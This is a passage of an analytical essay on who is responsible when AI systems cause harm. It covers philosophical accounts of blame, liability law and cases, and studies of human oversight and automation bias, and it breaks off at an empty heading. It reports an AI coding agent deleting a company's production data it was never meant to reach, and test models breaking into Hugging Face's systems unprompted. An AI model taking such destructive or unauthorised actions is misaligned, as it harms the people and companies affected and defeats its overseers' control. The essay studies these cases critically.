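The scores for PocketOS add up to 4, which may seem untidy to anyone who wants to divide responsibility like a bill. Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026), in *The Accountability Horizon*, require shares that add up to 1, and present a theorem that in some groups of people and AI agents no fair division exists. They lay down four axioms:

1. **Attributability.** An agent gets a share only if its action affected the probability of the outcome.
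2. **Foreseeability Bound.** An agent's share cannot exceed the probability that it could have given to the outcome, knowing what it knew and what it was about to do.
3. **Non-Vacuity.** At least one agent's share reaches some fixed minimum.
4. **Completeness.** The shares add up to 1.

The theorem is about groups in which people and AI agents influence one another in a loop. For example, a diagnostic model advises a treatment model, a physician reviews the treatment, and her response goes back to the diagnostic model. Tibebu and Shemtaga measure an AI agent's autonomy by multiplying two fractions: how often it acts outside what its supervisor would approve, and how much of what it believes is independent of the supervisor's beliefs. Λ is the lowest such product among the AI agents in these loops.

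They argue that nobody in the loop can foresee its results with a probability above 1 − Λ. If the smallest loop has n members, their shares can total at most n(1 − Λ). Completeness requires a total of 1, so no division is possible once Λ exceeds 1 − 1/n, a threshold they call the accountability horizon. For a loop of three, the horizon is 2/3. When Λ is 0.7, the shares can total only 3 × 0.3 = 0.9, which leaves a tenth of the responsibility unassigned.

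Tibebu and Shemtaga assign illustrative values to several systems. The medical loop has a Λ of 0.175, far below its horizon, and a group of traders and trading agents has a Λ of 0.621, just below its horizon. They also simulate 3,000 random groups, all of which behave as the theorem predicts. They acknowledge that this checks whether the model is consistent, not whether it describes real systems.

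The proof does not need all four axioms. Tibebu and Shemtaga acknowledge that the contradiction arises without Non-Vacuity. Attributability is also unnecessary, because they assume that an agent can foresee an outcome only if its action affects it. An agent outside the loop therefore cannot foresee the loop's results, so the Foreseeability Bound already sets its share at zero. Completeness is hardly a separate axiom, since they define the shares as fractions that add up to 1. The contradiction comes from combining that requirement with the Foreseeability Bound.

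The Foreseeability Bound and Completeness conflict even without any AI. Suppose a driver overtakes on a blind bend, knowing she has a 1 in 100 chance of killing someone, and does kill someone, with nobody else contributing. The Foreseeability Bound limits her share of responsibility to 0.01, but Completeness requires it to be 1. This case has no loop, yet Tibebu and Shemtaga hold that a fair division always exists when there is no loop.

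The mistake is in the Foreseeability Bound. Most people would hold the driver fully responsible for the death, because she knew the risk and took it for no good reason. The size of the risk affects how reckless she was, but it doesn't leave 99% of the responsibility unassigned. Chockler and Halpern define responsibility and blame separately, so her degree of responsibility is 1 and her degree of blame is 0.01. Neither measure has to sum to a fixed total across agents.

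High autonomy also does not stop people from foreseeing a likely outcome. A trader may be unable to predict any single move the agents make and still know that the loop loses money nine days out of ten. She can then foresee a loss with a probability of 0.9, however high Λ is.

Anyone who insists that no person's share of responsibility may exceed that person's foresight must still accept that some responsibility will go unassigned, with or without AI. Tibebu and Shemtaga suggest assigning responsibility to coalitions instead, and say that the impossibility disappears if only the group as a whole needs to have caused the outcome. But the foresight limit on each person's share would also have to be dropped, because it would still keep the total below 1.

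### When a company is responsible and its members are not

The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit argue that some groups are agents in their own right, because a group's decision can differ from what its members would decide. For example, three directors might have to decide whether to release an AI agent. Company policy is to release a product only if it is safe enough and customers need it, and the board votes on each question separately.

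| Director | Is it safe enough? | Do customers need it? | Would the director release it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ben | Yes | No | No |
| Cara | No | Yes | No |
| Board's majority | Yes | Yes | |

The votes on safety and need both pass two to one, so the company releases the agent even though two of the three directors think it should not. If the agent then hurts someone, Cara can say she thought it was unsafe, and Ben can say he saw no need for it. Ana can say each of her colleagues agreed with her on one question, though only Ben agreed that the agent was safe.

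List and Pettit hold that a group is fit to be held responsible if it faces a morally significant choice, can form judgments about the options and can control which one it takes. A company with a board, a research department and the power to revise its policies can meet these conditions. It could have noticed that its procedure approves products that most directors oppose, and changed the procedure.

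The directors could also have noticed that the procedure was bad, so they may share the blame for keeping it. A company's responsibility does not automatically excuse the people in it. Holding the company responsible is most useful when those people have left, or when each made only a small and forgivable mistake, because the company can still explain what happened, pay and change how it works. But a company cannot feel guilt, and its fines fall on shareholders and staff who may have done nothing wrong. Fines also don't satisfy everyone who wants individuals punished, as Danaher noted of the banks.

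Group agency also does not extend across separate companies. Anthropic, Anysphere, Railway and PocketOS had no common procedure for deciding whether an AI agent should be able to delete live data. Each may be responsible for its own choice, but the four did not form a group agent that could be responsible for how those choices combined. They could have reduced the danger by agreeing in advance which of them would ensure that a person approved every deletion.

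### Whether a machine can take a share

List extended the argument to machines in his 2021 article *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*. Companies and AI systems are both non-human agents that pursue goals and affect people. If a company can be responsible without being conscious, he argues, an AI system might be too, provided it could make moral judgments and act on them. He proposes that regulators allow autonomous systems in high-stakes settings only if engineers have built them to function as moral agents, or if someone else has agreed to accept liability.

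One weakness of the comparison between companies and AI systems is that a company can make moral judgments because it has people in it. Railway could recognise that immediate deletion was dangerous because its engineers could. An AI system has no members, so this understanding would have to come from the system itself. List can reply that only the ability to judge matters, wherever it comes from, but then the example of companies does little to show that a machine could have that ability.

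Sven Nyholm, a philosopher of technology, thinks people can call machines agents without giving them any responsibility. In a 2018 article on human–robot collaboration, he argues that self-driving cars and military robots act in a limited sense, but as the junior partners of people who set their goals and can stop or modify them. To determine who is responsible, he would ask who supervises the machine, who can switch it off and whose preferences it follows.

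In the PocketOS case, these questions have more than one answer. PocketOS set the task and could have ended it. Anysphere and Anthropic could change how the agent behaved for every customer. Nobody could have stopped the deletion in the nine seconds it took, so supervision mattered less than the choices made beforehand. Nyholm's account fits the case well, but "collaboration" suggests that the partners know what the others are doing, and PocketOS did not know that its agent could reach the production data.

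After the deletion, Crane asked the agent to explain itself. It wrote a confession that listed the safety rules it had broken and admitted to guessing. *Agency and Architectural Limits* (Sarma, 2026) would call this an imitation of responsibility. It argues that language models trained on human preferences cannot be governed by norms, and so cannot be accountable for breaking them.

According to Sarma, anything governed by norms must treat some boundaries as absolute, without trading them against other goods, and must stop when it is about to cross one, even if continuing seems likely to bring a better result. A human pilot whose instruments contradict one another should stop relying on them, while an autopilot may keep calculating from meaningless readings. In the usual method of training, people rank a model's answers, a second model turns the rankings into a single score, and further training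 raises that score. This puts truth, politeness and safety on the same scale, so Sarma concludes that the trained system cannot treat any of them as absolute.

How training works is not enough to support this conclusion about what it produces. Natural selection also works on a single quantity, reproductive success, yet it produced people who refuse to do certain things whatever they are offered. Sarma replies that people use optimisation without being wholly determined by it. But training sets a model's weights, and the model does not normally calculate its reward when it answers a user. Someone would have to examine how the trained network makes decisions to know whether it has anything like a firm boundary.

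The confession is still poor evidence of responsibility, because training rewards text that people approve of, and people approve of apologies. An engineer who wrote the same words might lose her job, and would probably be more careful with the next database. The agent faced no such consequence and would be no safer on its next task unless somebody changed the model, its instructions or its permissions.

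### Legal personhood for agents

*A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* treats personhood as a bundle of rights and duties that communities grant for practical reasons and can split up. For example, an AI system could have the duty to pay for harm without the right to vote. The paper sets aside the question of what machines understand.

The paper's main precedent is maritime law, under which a claimant can sue a ship itself, and a court can arrest and sell it if the owners do not come forward. The rule exists because ships can do great damage while their owners are abroad or hidden behind shell companies, not because anyone thinks the ship did wrong. The paper describes a hypothetical AI agent that earns enough to pay for its own servers and keeps running for years after its owner dies. If the agent then hurts someone, a court could seize its money or order its software shut down, as long as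 it had a registered identity.

Sarma's argument does not count against this proposal, since a ship cannot follow norms either. But the paper also suggests that communities could assign culpability to an AI without deciding whether it is conscious. This uses "culpability" too broadly, because taking an agent's money compensates the victim without showing that the agent deserved blame.

The comparison with ships is imperfect even for compensation. A ship is expensive and hard to copy, so arresting it usually prompts an owner to come forward or at least raises some money. Software costs almost nothing to copy, so a copy of an arrested agent could be running elsewhere the next day, and the victim would have to rely on whatever money the agent held.

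Critics worry that companies would use AI persons to avoid liability, an objection Joanna Bryson, Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant made in 2017. A company could set up a risky agent as a separate legal person, give it $50,000 and collect its profits every month. If the agent did $2 million of damage, its victims would recover 2.5% of their losses, and the company would keep the profits it had already collected. Human owners do similar things with thinly funded companies, but those companies have directors whom a court can question.

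A legislature could require every AI person to carry insurance and keep its owner liable too. That would deal with most of the danger, but also remove most of the reason for making the agent a person, because the victim could already sue the owner and the insurer. In the PocketOS case, all four companies were easy to identify, so adding the agent as a fifth defendant with no money would only have given them someone else to blame.

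That leaves the agent without an owner. Even in that case, participants in Lima and colleagues' studies were unwilling to let automated agents hold assets, which the plan requires. It may be simpler to prevent ownerless agents by requiring anyone who launches an agent to name a successor who will take it over or shut it down.

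## How the law assigns liability for autonomous systems

People harmed by an autonomous system rarely need to sue the machine, because they can nearly always sue a company that has money or insurance. Whether that company has to pay depends on what the victim must prove about it.

### Four kinds of liability

In a negligence claim, the victim must show that the defendant failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the harm. Strict liability makes a defendant pay for the harm an activity causes, even if the defendant was careful. American courts apply it to activities such as blasting with explosives and keeping wild animals. Product liability makes a manufacturer pay when a defective product hurts someone, and the victim usually has to prove the defect rather than carelessness. Vicarious liability makes one party pay for another's wrong, as when an employer pays for a crash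 that its delivery driver carelessly caused at work.

Negligence and vicarious liability both require that somebody was at fault, although under vicarious liability someone else may have to pay. A person can be legally at fault without being blameworthy. In 1971 an English court held a learner driver to the standard of an experienced one and found her negligent even though she was doing her best.

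The man whose hip the driverless taxi broke would probably lose a negligence claim, because the developer, the taxi firm and the regulator all took reasonable care. Vicarious liability would not help him either, because no employee did anything wrong. Some lawyers propose treating the car like an employee, so that the firm would pay whenever the car drove in a way that would be negligent in a person, but courts have generally required a human wrongdoer. He has a better claim in product liability, because people can reasonably expect a driverless car not to mistake a mirror for empty road. Under strict liability, he would only have to show that the car hit him.

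Product liability sometimes depends on fault, even though it sounds as if it doesn't. To decide whether a design is defective, many American courts ask whether the manufacturer could have used a safer one at a reasonable cost, which is close to asking whether the manufacturer was careful.

### The excuse that the machine acted alone

When Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, Moffatt asked a chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that customers who had already travelled could claim the reduced fare within 90 days of buying their ticket, but it linked to a page that ruled out claims after travel. Moffatt flew from Vancouver to Toronto and back at full price, and the airline refused a refund. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims, ordered the airline to pay $650.88 in damages,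 plus interest and fees.

Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information its agents, servants or representatives gave, including a chatbot. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, took this to mean that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", which he called "a remarkable submission". He held that the chatbot was part of the airline's website, and that customers had no reason to check one part of it against another.

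The decision does not make companies liable for everything their chatbots tell people. Moffatt's claim was for negligent misrepresentation, so Rivers had to find that Air Canada had failed to take reasonable care. He had little evidence about this because the airline did not tell him what kind of chatbot it was. A company that brought records of thorough testing might do better. The decision does not bind other courts, but it shows how weak the excuse looks in an ordinary consumer dispute.

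A German court went further in a case about Google's AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries in its search results. When someone searched for a Munich publisher together with the German word for a scam, the summary began with "yes" and described subscription traps and frequent changes of name. It had confused the publisher with other companies, and none of the pages it linked to made that connection. In LG München I (2026), the Munich Regional Court I ordered Google on 28 May 2026 to stop making most of these claims about the publisher and a related company. Each breach could cost Google up to €250,000.

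German courts had long held that search engines need not check the pages they link to unless someone reports an obvious violation of the law. The Munich court decided that AI Overviews were different because the AI wrote its own text and added claims found in none of its sources. Google had introduced the AI, and only Google could influence its algorithms, so the court treated the summaries as Google's own statements. It held Google responsible for sentences that nobody there had chosen, because Google controlled the system that produced them. Matthias would not accept this as a ground for blame. But the order was an injunction, and German law allows a court to stop an unlawful statement without finding fault. A claim for damages would normally require intent or negligence.

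The court also argued that a narrower rule would leave the publishers unprotected, because they could not sue the websites, which had never made the claims. If Google had to act only on obvious violations, it could ignore any falsehood that took some checking to detect. This argument is better at showing who should correct mistakes than who is culpable, since a victim's need for a culprit does not make anyone culpable. Google could have compared the summary with the pages it cited, but had not done so even after the publishers complained by email and through its online form.

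Google said it would appeal, according to *German court holds Google liable for fake AI answers* (Connor, 2026). Other courts may also disagree with the Munich judgment. Four days after it, a Berlin court hearing a case about trademarks and unfair competition refused to treat AI summaries as Google's own commercial communication. It reasoned that users understand the summaries to be drawn from other people's websites, according to the law firm Grünecker's *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026). In *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, Vetrugno sees German courts converging on the Munich view and cites rulings from Frankfurt, Hamburg and Hamm. That seems premature given the Berlin decision, though the Federal Court of Justice may be able to settle the matter in the Hamm case.

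California's AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, added section 1714.46 to the state's Civil Code. Under that section, defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly harmed someone may not argue in their defence that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". In *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025), Assemblywoman Maggy Krell, who wrote the bill, called it a "simple but powerful guardrail" and pointed to cases in which AI had coaxed children into self-harm or suicide.

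California's AB 316 in effect removes the defence that nobody controlled the machine, but it does not give victims a new claim. They still have to prove their case, often under the state's general rule that people are responsible for injuries they cause through a lack of ordinary care. Defendants may still bring evidence about causation, foreseeability and other people's share of the fault. For example, a developer could try to show that no competent engineer would have expected the harm, which is when a true gap in culpability is most likely.

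AB 316 would be more useful in a case like the PocketOS deletion, where the companies had several people to blame. If California law applied, neither Anysphere nor Anthropic could use the agent's autonomy as a defense, though each could argue that PocketOS had been careless with its access token. The statute might not stop Railway from blaming a "rogue customer AI", because Railway had not developed or modified the agent and arguably had not used it.

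### Defective software in Europe

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, *Liability for defective products* (European Parliament and Council, 2024), replaces a 1985 law. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put it into national law, and it covers products that reach the market after that date. An injured person must prove that a product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless.

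Software now counts as a product, whether it runs on a device or in the cloud. Free and open-source software is exempt if its makers supply it outside any commercial activity. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. In deciding whether a product is defective, a court must consider how its ability to keep learning affects its safety. According to the preamble, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm that behaviour causes.

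This comes close to answering Matthias directly. Even if nobody could blame the maker of his galloping robot dog, the maker could still have to pay under the directive. A manufacturer can normally escape liability by showing that a defect probably arose after the product went on sale, but not if the defect comes from software, or from a missing safety update, that was still within the manufacturer's control.

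The directive also makes it easier to prove a case against an opaque system. If a claim is plausible, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. The court must presume that the product was defective in any of three situations:

- The manufacturer fails to disclose the evidence.
- The product breaks mandatory safety rules that exist to prevent this kind of harm.
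- The product obviously malfunctioned in ordinary or foreseeable use.

If technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, the victim only has to show that the product was likely defective or that the defect likely caused the damage. The manufacturer can try to disprove any of these presumptions. In the taxi case, the injured man's lawyer could ask for the car's records, and if the developer refused, it would have to prove that its software was not defective.

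The directive compensates individuals but not companies. It covers death, injury and medically recognised psychological harm. It also covers damage to property, unless people use it only for work, and the loss or corruption of data that they do not use for work at all. PocketOS could not claim compensation under the directive for its lost business records, and Moffatt could not claim the cost of a flight.

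The directive also lets a manufacturer avoid liability by proving that scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect while the product was in its control. Member states may remove this defence. Where they keep it, liability again depends partly on foresight, although the standard is much stricter than in negligence. The taxi's developer could not use the defence, because driving the car towards a mirror would have revealed the fault. A manufacturer might succeed if an AI system failed in a way that no researcher yet knew how to test for. Matthias's conclusion still holds in this narrow kind of case, so some victims who can blame nobody may also get no compensation.

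The European Commission had proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, for claims that depend on fault. It would have let courts order the disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems. According to the law firm Freshfields, in *Artificial Intelligence Liability Directive*, it would also have created rebuttable presumptions about breach and causation. If a claimant showed that the defendant had broken a relevant duty of care, a court could in some circumstances have presumed that this breach led to the AI's output.

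The proposed directive would have helped people whose losses fall outside product liability. Suppose a woman suspects that a company's hiring software rejected her because of her sex. She has no injury or damaged property, so she needs another kind of claim, and she may have to prove how the employer's conduct affected a decision whose workings she cannot see. Discrimination law may help her with part of this, but the directive would have given her more help.

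The Commission announced in its 2025 work programme that it would withdraw the proposed AI Liability Directive. Kroet (2025) reports in *EU Commission confirms ditching of AI liability and patents proposals* that some lawmakers and member states resisted. The withdrawal became official in October 2025, according to the European Parliament's *AI liability directive*. The proposal would not have made anyone liable without fault. Its withdrawal matters most for claims against hospitals, employers and others that use AI they did not make, because victims will often still have to prove negligence under national rules.

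### Dividing the bill after a Tesla crash

On 25 April 2019 George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with the Autopilot driver-assistance system switched on. He dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 miles per hour and hit a parked SUV. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22 and standing beside the SUV, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

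In August 2025 a federal jury found Tesla 33% responsible and McGee 67% responsible (Claims Journal, 2026). The jury put the victims' losses at about $129 million, so Tesla's share was roughly $43 million. It also awarded $200 million in punitive damages, bringing Tesla's total to $243 million.

The jury's percentages had to add up to 100 because they divided liability for the losses. Chockler and Halpern's measure would give both Tesla and McGee a score of 1 if the crash would not have happened without both the driver's inattention and the flaw in the car. The two results are compatible because a jury can hold a company liable for a third of the losses without finding that it caused only a third of the death.

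McGee was plainly at fault, so the case does not involve a responsibility gap. It is important because the jury still held Tesla partly liable for what happened when he stopped paying attention, even though the company's system left a human driver in charge.

Less than a fifth of the award is compensation, and the rest is punitive damages. Punitive damages require misconduct, so they express blame in a way that ordinary product liability does not. In February 2026 Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict, and Tesla appealed to the federal Eleventh Circuit, where the case was still pending that summer. The legal group WLF argued to that court that Tesla did nothing reprehensible enough to deserve punishment (*Benavides v. Telsa, Inc*, 2026). The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, also objects that the verdict would oblige carmakers to adopt features that are not standard in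 the industry (*Benavides v. Tesla Inc*, 2026).

If the appeals court cancelled only the punitive damages, Tesla would still owe about $43 million in compensation. Compensation covers the plaintiffs' losses, while punitive damages punish the company's conduct, so a court can reject one and uphold the other.

### A break-in that nobody ordered

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had entered the systems of another company, Hugging Face, without anyone telling them to. Stan (2026) observes in *When a rogue AI agent hacks a company, who is liable?* that the law would be clear if a person had done this. Himmelreich uses this contrast between human and machine actions to define a responsibility gap.

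OpenAI acknowledged that its models were the cause, so the company behind them was already known. On 29 September a public interest law group sued OpenAI, accusing it of "knowingly employing an unfair business practice that threatens serious harm on the public" (Walker, 2026, *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs*). That accusation concerns the danger to the public, so the group could win without establishing what OpenAI owes Hugging Face.

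The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, is also investigating. *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* (Capelouto and Gold, 2026) reports that the inquiry began before the incident and covers both AI companies and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026) reports that the agency had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic by mid-October.

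According to Zweifel-Keegan's *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem*, FTC chair Andrew Ferguson thinks Congress should consider new powers only if existing product liability and consumer protection law proves insufficient. Ferguson also objects to companies talking about AI agents as if they were people, because he thinks this helps the companies avoid liability. He said that "if someone tells a tool to do something, and the tool does it," nobody would ask what to do about the tool.

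He is right that calling a model "rogue" can distract people from the company that ran it. But his example assumes that the tool did what someone told it to do, and nobody told OpenAI's models to enter Hugging Face. A closer comparison is a demolition firm whose equipment damages the house next door. The firm did not order that damage, but it chose to do dangerous work nearby, and a court can make it pay because it was careless or even if it was careful.

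In 2024, as a commissioner, Ferguson dissented when the FTC penalised Rytr, whose AI writing tool could produce fake customer reviews. He argued that the agency should not punish the developer of a general tool for other people's potential misuse of it. That objection has less force here, since OpenAI was running its own models in its own tests. The FTC can find a practice unfair without proving that anyone intended harm, but it must show that the practice causes, or is likely to cause, substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid. That may be difficult if the main victim was another technology company.

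Criminal law is harder to apply. The main American hacking statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, applies to a person who intentionally accesses a computer without permission. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told a Senate subcommittee that the actions of autonomous agents are not independent of their creators, but that hacking laws are poorly suited to holding those creators liable. Gabriel Weil, who teaches law in Houston, fears that an agent could do something that would be a crime if a person did it, "and yet no one could be liable under current law" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*).

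In 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student, released a program that spread across the internet by itself and did far more damage than he expected. A jury convicted him under the same statute, even though the program acted independently. An appeals court upheld the conviction in 1991 because he had written the program to enter other people's computers and so had intended the access, even if he had not intended the damage. Unless someone at OpenAI meant its models to enter a computer without permission, this reasoning does not apply to the company's staff. It does not easily apply to OpenAI either, because American courts usually convict a company based on the acts and intentions of its employees.

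Weil's warning is too broad if it covers every kind of liability. Hugging Face could sue for negligence, which requires no intent, and argue that a company testing powerful models should have contained them better. Hugging Face might still recover little, because in negligence cases American courts often refuse to compensate purely financial losses, such as the cost of investigating a break-in.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress that the best way to guarantee safety is to make AI's creators liable for what they build. Two bills would do this in different ways. The bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy would make a developer liable if it had not reasonably restricted its models' ability to hack. A draft by Representative Lori Trahan would make developers pay for harm even when they had taken reasonable care. If OpenAI's precautions turned out to be reasonable, a victim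 could recover damages only under Trahan's rule. In December 2026, *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?* (Rossini, 2026) still described essential gaps in legal liability, especially for model developers.

### What a payment can settle

Liability without fault is best at compensating victims. The victim does not have to identify a careless engineer among hundreds of careful ones, and the company can spread the cost through its prices or insurance. This seems fair even if the company did nothing wrong, because it chose to run the risk and hoped to profit from it, while the victim did neither.

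Strict liability can also improve incentives. Suppose a taxi firm could spend $1 million a year refitting its cars to prevent ten accidents a year, each causing $200,000 of harm. Under strict liability, the accidents would cost the firm $2 million a year, so it would refit the cars without waiting for anyone to prove that it should. Under negligence, it might skip the refit and hope that no victim discovered it was possible. But if the refit cost $3 million a year, a firm that cared only about money would let the accidents happen and pay for them. If society thinks some of those injuries are unacceptable even when victims are compensated, it needs a safety rule as well as a right to compensation.

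Liability also gives a company less incentive to prevent harm when the possible damage exceeds what the company could pay. A start-up with $10 million has the same amount to lose whether its agent does $10 million of damage or $500 million. Compulsory insurance would help victims, and would also improve safety if insurers charged careless companies more.

Under strict liability, a careful company and a reckless one may owe the same compensation, so an order to pay it does not show whether the company deserved blame. Punitive damages do indicate blame, so the part of Tesla's appeal that challenges them is about blame as well as money.

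A rule that ignores fault can make an explanation less likely. In a negligence case, the company's decisions are the central issue, and witnesses may have to describe them in public. When the victim need only prove that the car hit him, neither side has to ask how the company tested it. A quick, confidential settlement can then leave his daughter without an explanation. The EU's disclosure rules help claimants get the evidence they need to win, but they don't help someone who has already settled, because that person no longer has a claim.

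If a crime requires intent, someone who did not intend the harm is not guilty of it, even if compensation is paid. A legislature could instead make it a crime to test or release a dangerous agent recklessly. Prosecutors would then have to prove that someone knew of a serious risk beforehand and ignored it, not that she meant the agent to break into anything. Someone who took proper care would not be guilty, even if her company had to pay for the damage.

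## Keeping a human in the loop

Liability law mostly determines who pays after harm has occurred. Many rules for AI also require a person to supervise the machine while it works, in the hope that she will prevent the harm or at least be able to answer for it.

Suppose a company uses an AI agent to pay its suppliers. If a clerk has to approve each payment before it goes out, she is in the loop. If payments go out automatically but she watches them and can stop one, she is on the loop. If she only tells the agent to pay the month's invoices and reads its report afterwards, she oversees none of the steps.

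The main difference between a human reviewer being in the loop and on the loop is what happens when she does nothing. If she is in the loop, the agent can't pay an invoice without her approval, so suppliers wait for their money while she is at lunch. An agent that she oversees from on the loop pays unless she stops it, so it may pay a forged invoice before she gets back.

If an overseer is paying attention, it can make little difference whether she must act to approve a decision or act to stop it. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, modelled a weapon that picks out possible targets and an operator who decides whether it fires. In this model, an operator who considers every target and has all the time she needs has the same influence whether she must act to fire the weapon or act to stop it.

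### What an overseer needs

An overseer deserves blame for a machine's mistake only if she could have caught it and done something about it. Mao, Keung and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Requirements Engineering for GenAI-Enabled Software*, argue that at least one person must have both decisive control over what a system does and an informed understanding of it. These requirements are close to the control and knowledge conditions for blame, and meeting them in practice takes several things that the clerk may not have.

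An employee who reviews an AI agent's payments needs information that does not come only from the agent, such as the original invoice and the supplier's usual bank details. She needs enough time, since 600 payments in an eight-hour day would leave her 48 seconds for each. She needs the skill to recognise a forged invoice and the authority to stop a payment without first persuading a manager. She also needs a real alternative to approving a payment. If the company has no other way to pay its suppliers and marks her down for every delay, she may approve payments she doubts.

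Douer and Meyer describe a "double bind" in which someone has a duty but not the authority to carry it out. If a forged invoice gets past a clerk in that position, she has a good excuse, but her employer usually does not, because it set her quota and could have calculated how many seconds that left her to check each invoice.

### Why overseers miss errors

An overseer who has everything she needs may still trust the machine too much, a tendency psychologists call automation bias. It can lead to errors of omission, where she misses a problem because the machine raised no alarm, and errors of commission, where she follows the machine's advice despite evidence that it is wrong. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) reviews many studies that found such errors among both experts and beginners. In one study, London police officers using live facial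 recognition judged its matches to be correct three times as often as they were.

Oversight can become harder as machines improve. An organisation usually buys a system because it outperforms its staff at some task, and then asks the same staff to check its work. If the system is nearly always right, the staff get little practice at catching errors and have good reason not to expect them.

In a 2025 trial in Pakistan, Ihsan Qazi and colleagues gave 44 doctors six written cases, along with diagnostic advice from the language model GPT-4o. All the doctors had recently taken a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically. For half of them, the researchers had put deliberate errors into the advice on three of the six cases. Those doctors scored about 73% on average, compared with about 85% for the doctors with unaltered advice. The trial was small, and real advice would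 rarely be wrong half the time, but the errors lowered the scores of doctors who had been trained to question the advice and were free to ignore it.

In *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), Kyra Wilson and colleagues at the University of Washington asked 528 people to choose between equally qualified candidates for 16 occupations. Without AI advice, or with advice that showed no racial preference, participants chose candidates of different races at similar rates. When a simulated AI system favoured one race, participants also favoured that race, in some conditions up to 90% of the time.

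The hiring result is more worrying than the medical one in one respect. A doctor can catch a wrong diagnosis by examining the case. But when candidates are equally good, each biased recommendation is reasonable on its own, and the bias appears only when someone counts the choices across many vacancies. A recruiter who sees one vacancy at a time lacks the information to catch it, however careful she is, but her employer has that information.

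The European Commission's research centre found something similar among professionals. In *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), Alexia Gaudeul and colleagues tested 1,400 people who worked in recruitment or banking in Italy and Germany. Participants were as likely to follow a discriminatory system as one programmed to be fair. In interviews afterwards, they said they put their company's interests ahead of fairness, so some may have noticed the discrimination but seen no reason to object.

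Human reviewers sometimes catch a tool's errors. Green cites an evaluation of a tool that child-protection staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, use when deciding which families to investigate. The staff, who could compare the tool's score with the details of each call, overrode many of its errors.

The obvious remedies have had mixed results. According to the studies Green reviews, explanations of a machine's advice can make people trust it more even when it is wrong. Training reduces automation bias but doesn't eliminate it. People do better if they have to make a preliminary decision before seeing the machine's, but that takes almost as long as doing the work without the machine, so a company that bought the machine to save time has a reason not to require it.

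### Rules that rely on overseers

Green examined 41 laws, guidelines and other official documents on human oversight of government algorithms. Twenty restrict decisions that a machine makes alone. An agency can get around such a rule by having an official sign whatever the machine recommends. Fourteen stress that officials may use discretion, but when American judges depart from risk scores, they often do so to detain people whose scores favor release. The other seven require oversight to be "meaningful", but none defines the word precisely.

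Green illustrates the difficulty with *State v. Loomis*, in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult a commercial risk score called COMPAS when sentencing. The court worried about the score's accuracy and relied on judges' discretion as a safeguard. It upheld Loomis's sentence partly because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green argues that consulting the score is pointless if it can't change a sentence, and that if it can, the court should have asked whether it was good enough.

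He concludes that these policies cause harm as well as failing to prevent it, because they make people comfortable with systems they would otherwise reject. For example, suppose the clerk's company has strict automatic limits on payments, which let through 10 bad payments a month. It hires the clerk and drops the limits, thinking it no longer needs them, and the agent now attempts 30 bad payments a month. If she catches half of them, 15 get through, so the company is worse off than before it hired her, even though her work is useful.

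Green would require an agency to justify its use of an algorithm in writing, with evidence that the overseers can do what the agency expects of them, and to get public approval before using it. This puts the burden on the people who choose the system. It is better than abandoning oversight, because his evidence shows that human overseers are unreliable, not that they are useless. A clerk who catches half the bad payments is well worth having if the company keeps its other precautions.

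Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act is more detailed than most earlier rules. It covers high-risk systems, such as those that employers use to select job applicants. Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseer must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it behaves abnormally
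- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output
- stop the system safely

For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features, the EU AI Act requires two people to separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control. Article 26 requires deployers to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

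The Act therefore covers most of what an overseer needs. But neither article specifies how much time she must have for each decision or what share of errors she must catch. Qazi's trial also suggests that being aware of automation bias is a weak protection against it. A company could meet much of Article 14 with a good manual, a training course and a stop button, without ever testing whether its overseers notice errors.

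These duties do not apply yet. The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the date for most high-risk systems, but a package of amendments postponed it. The amendments came into force on 27 July 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates: 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in fields such as employment, education and migration, and 2 August 2028 for systems inside products already covered by EU safety law.

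### The death of Elaine Herzberg

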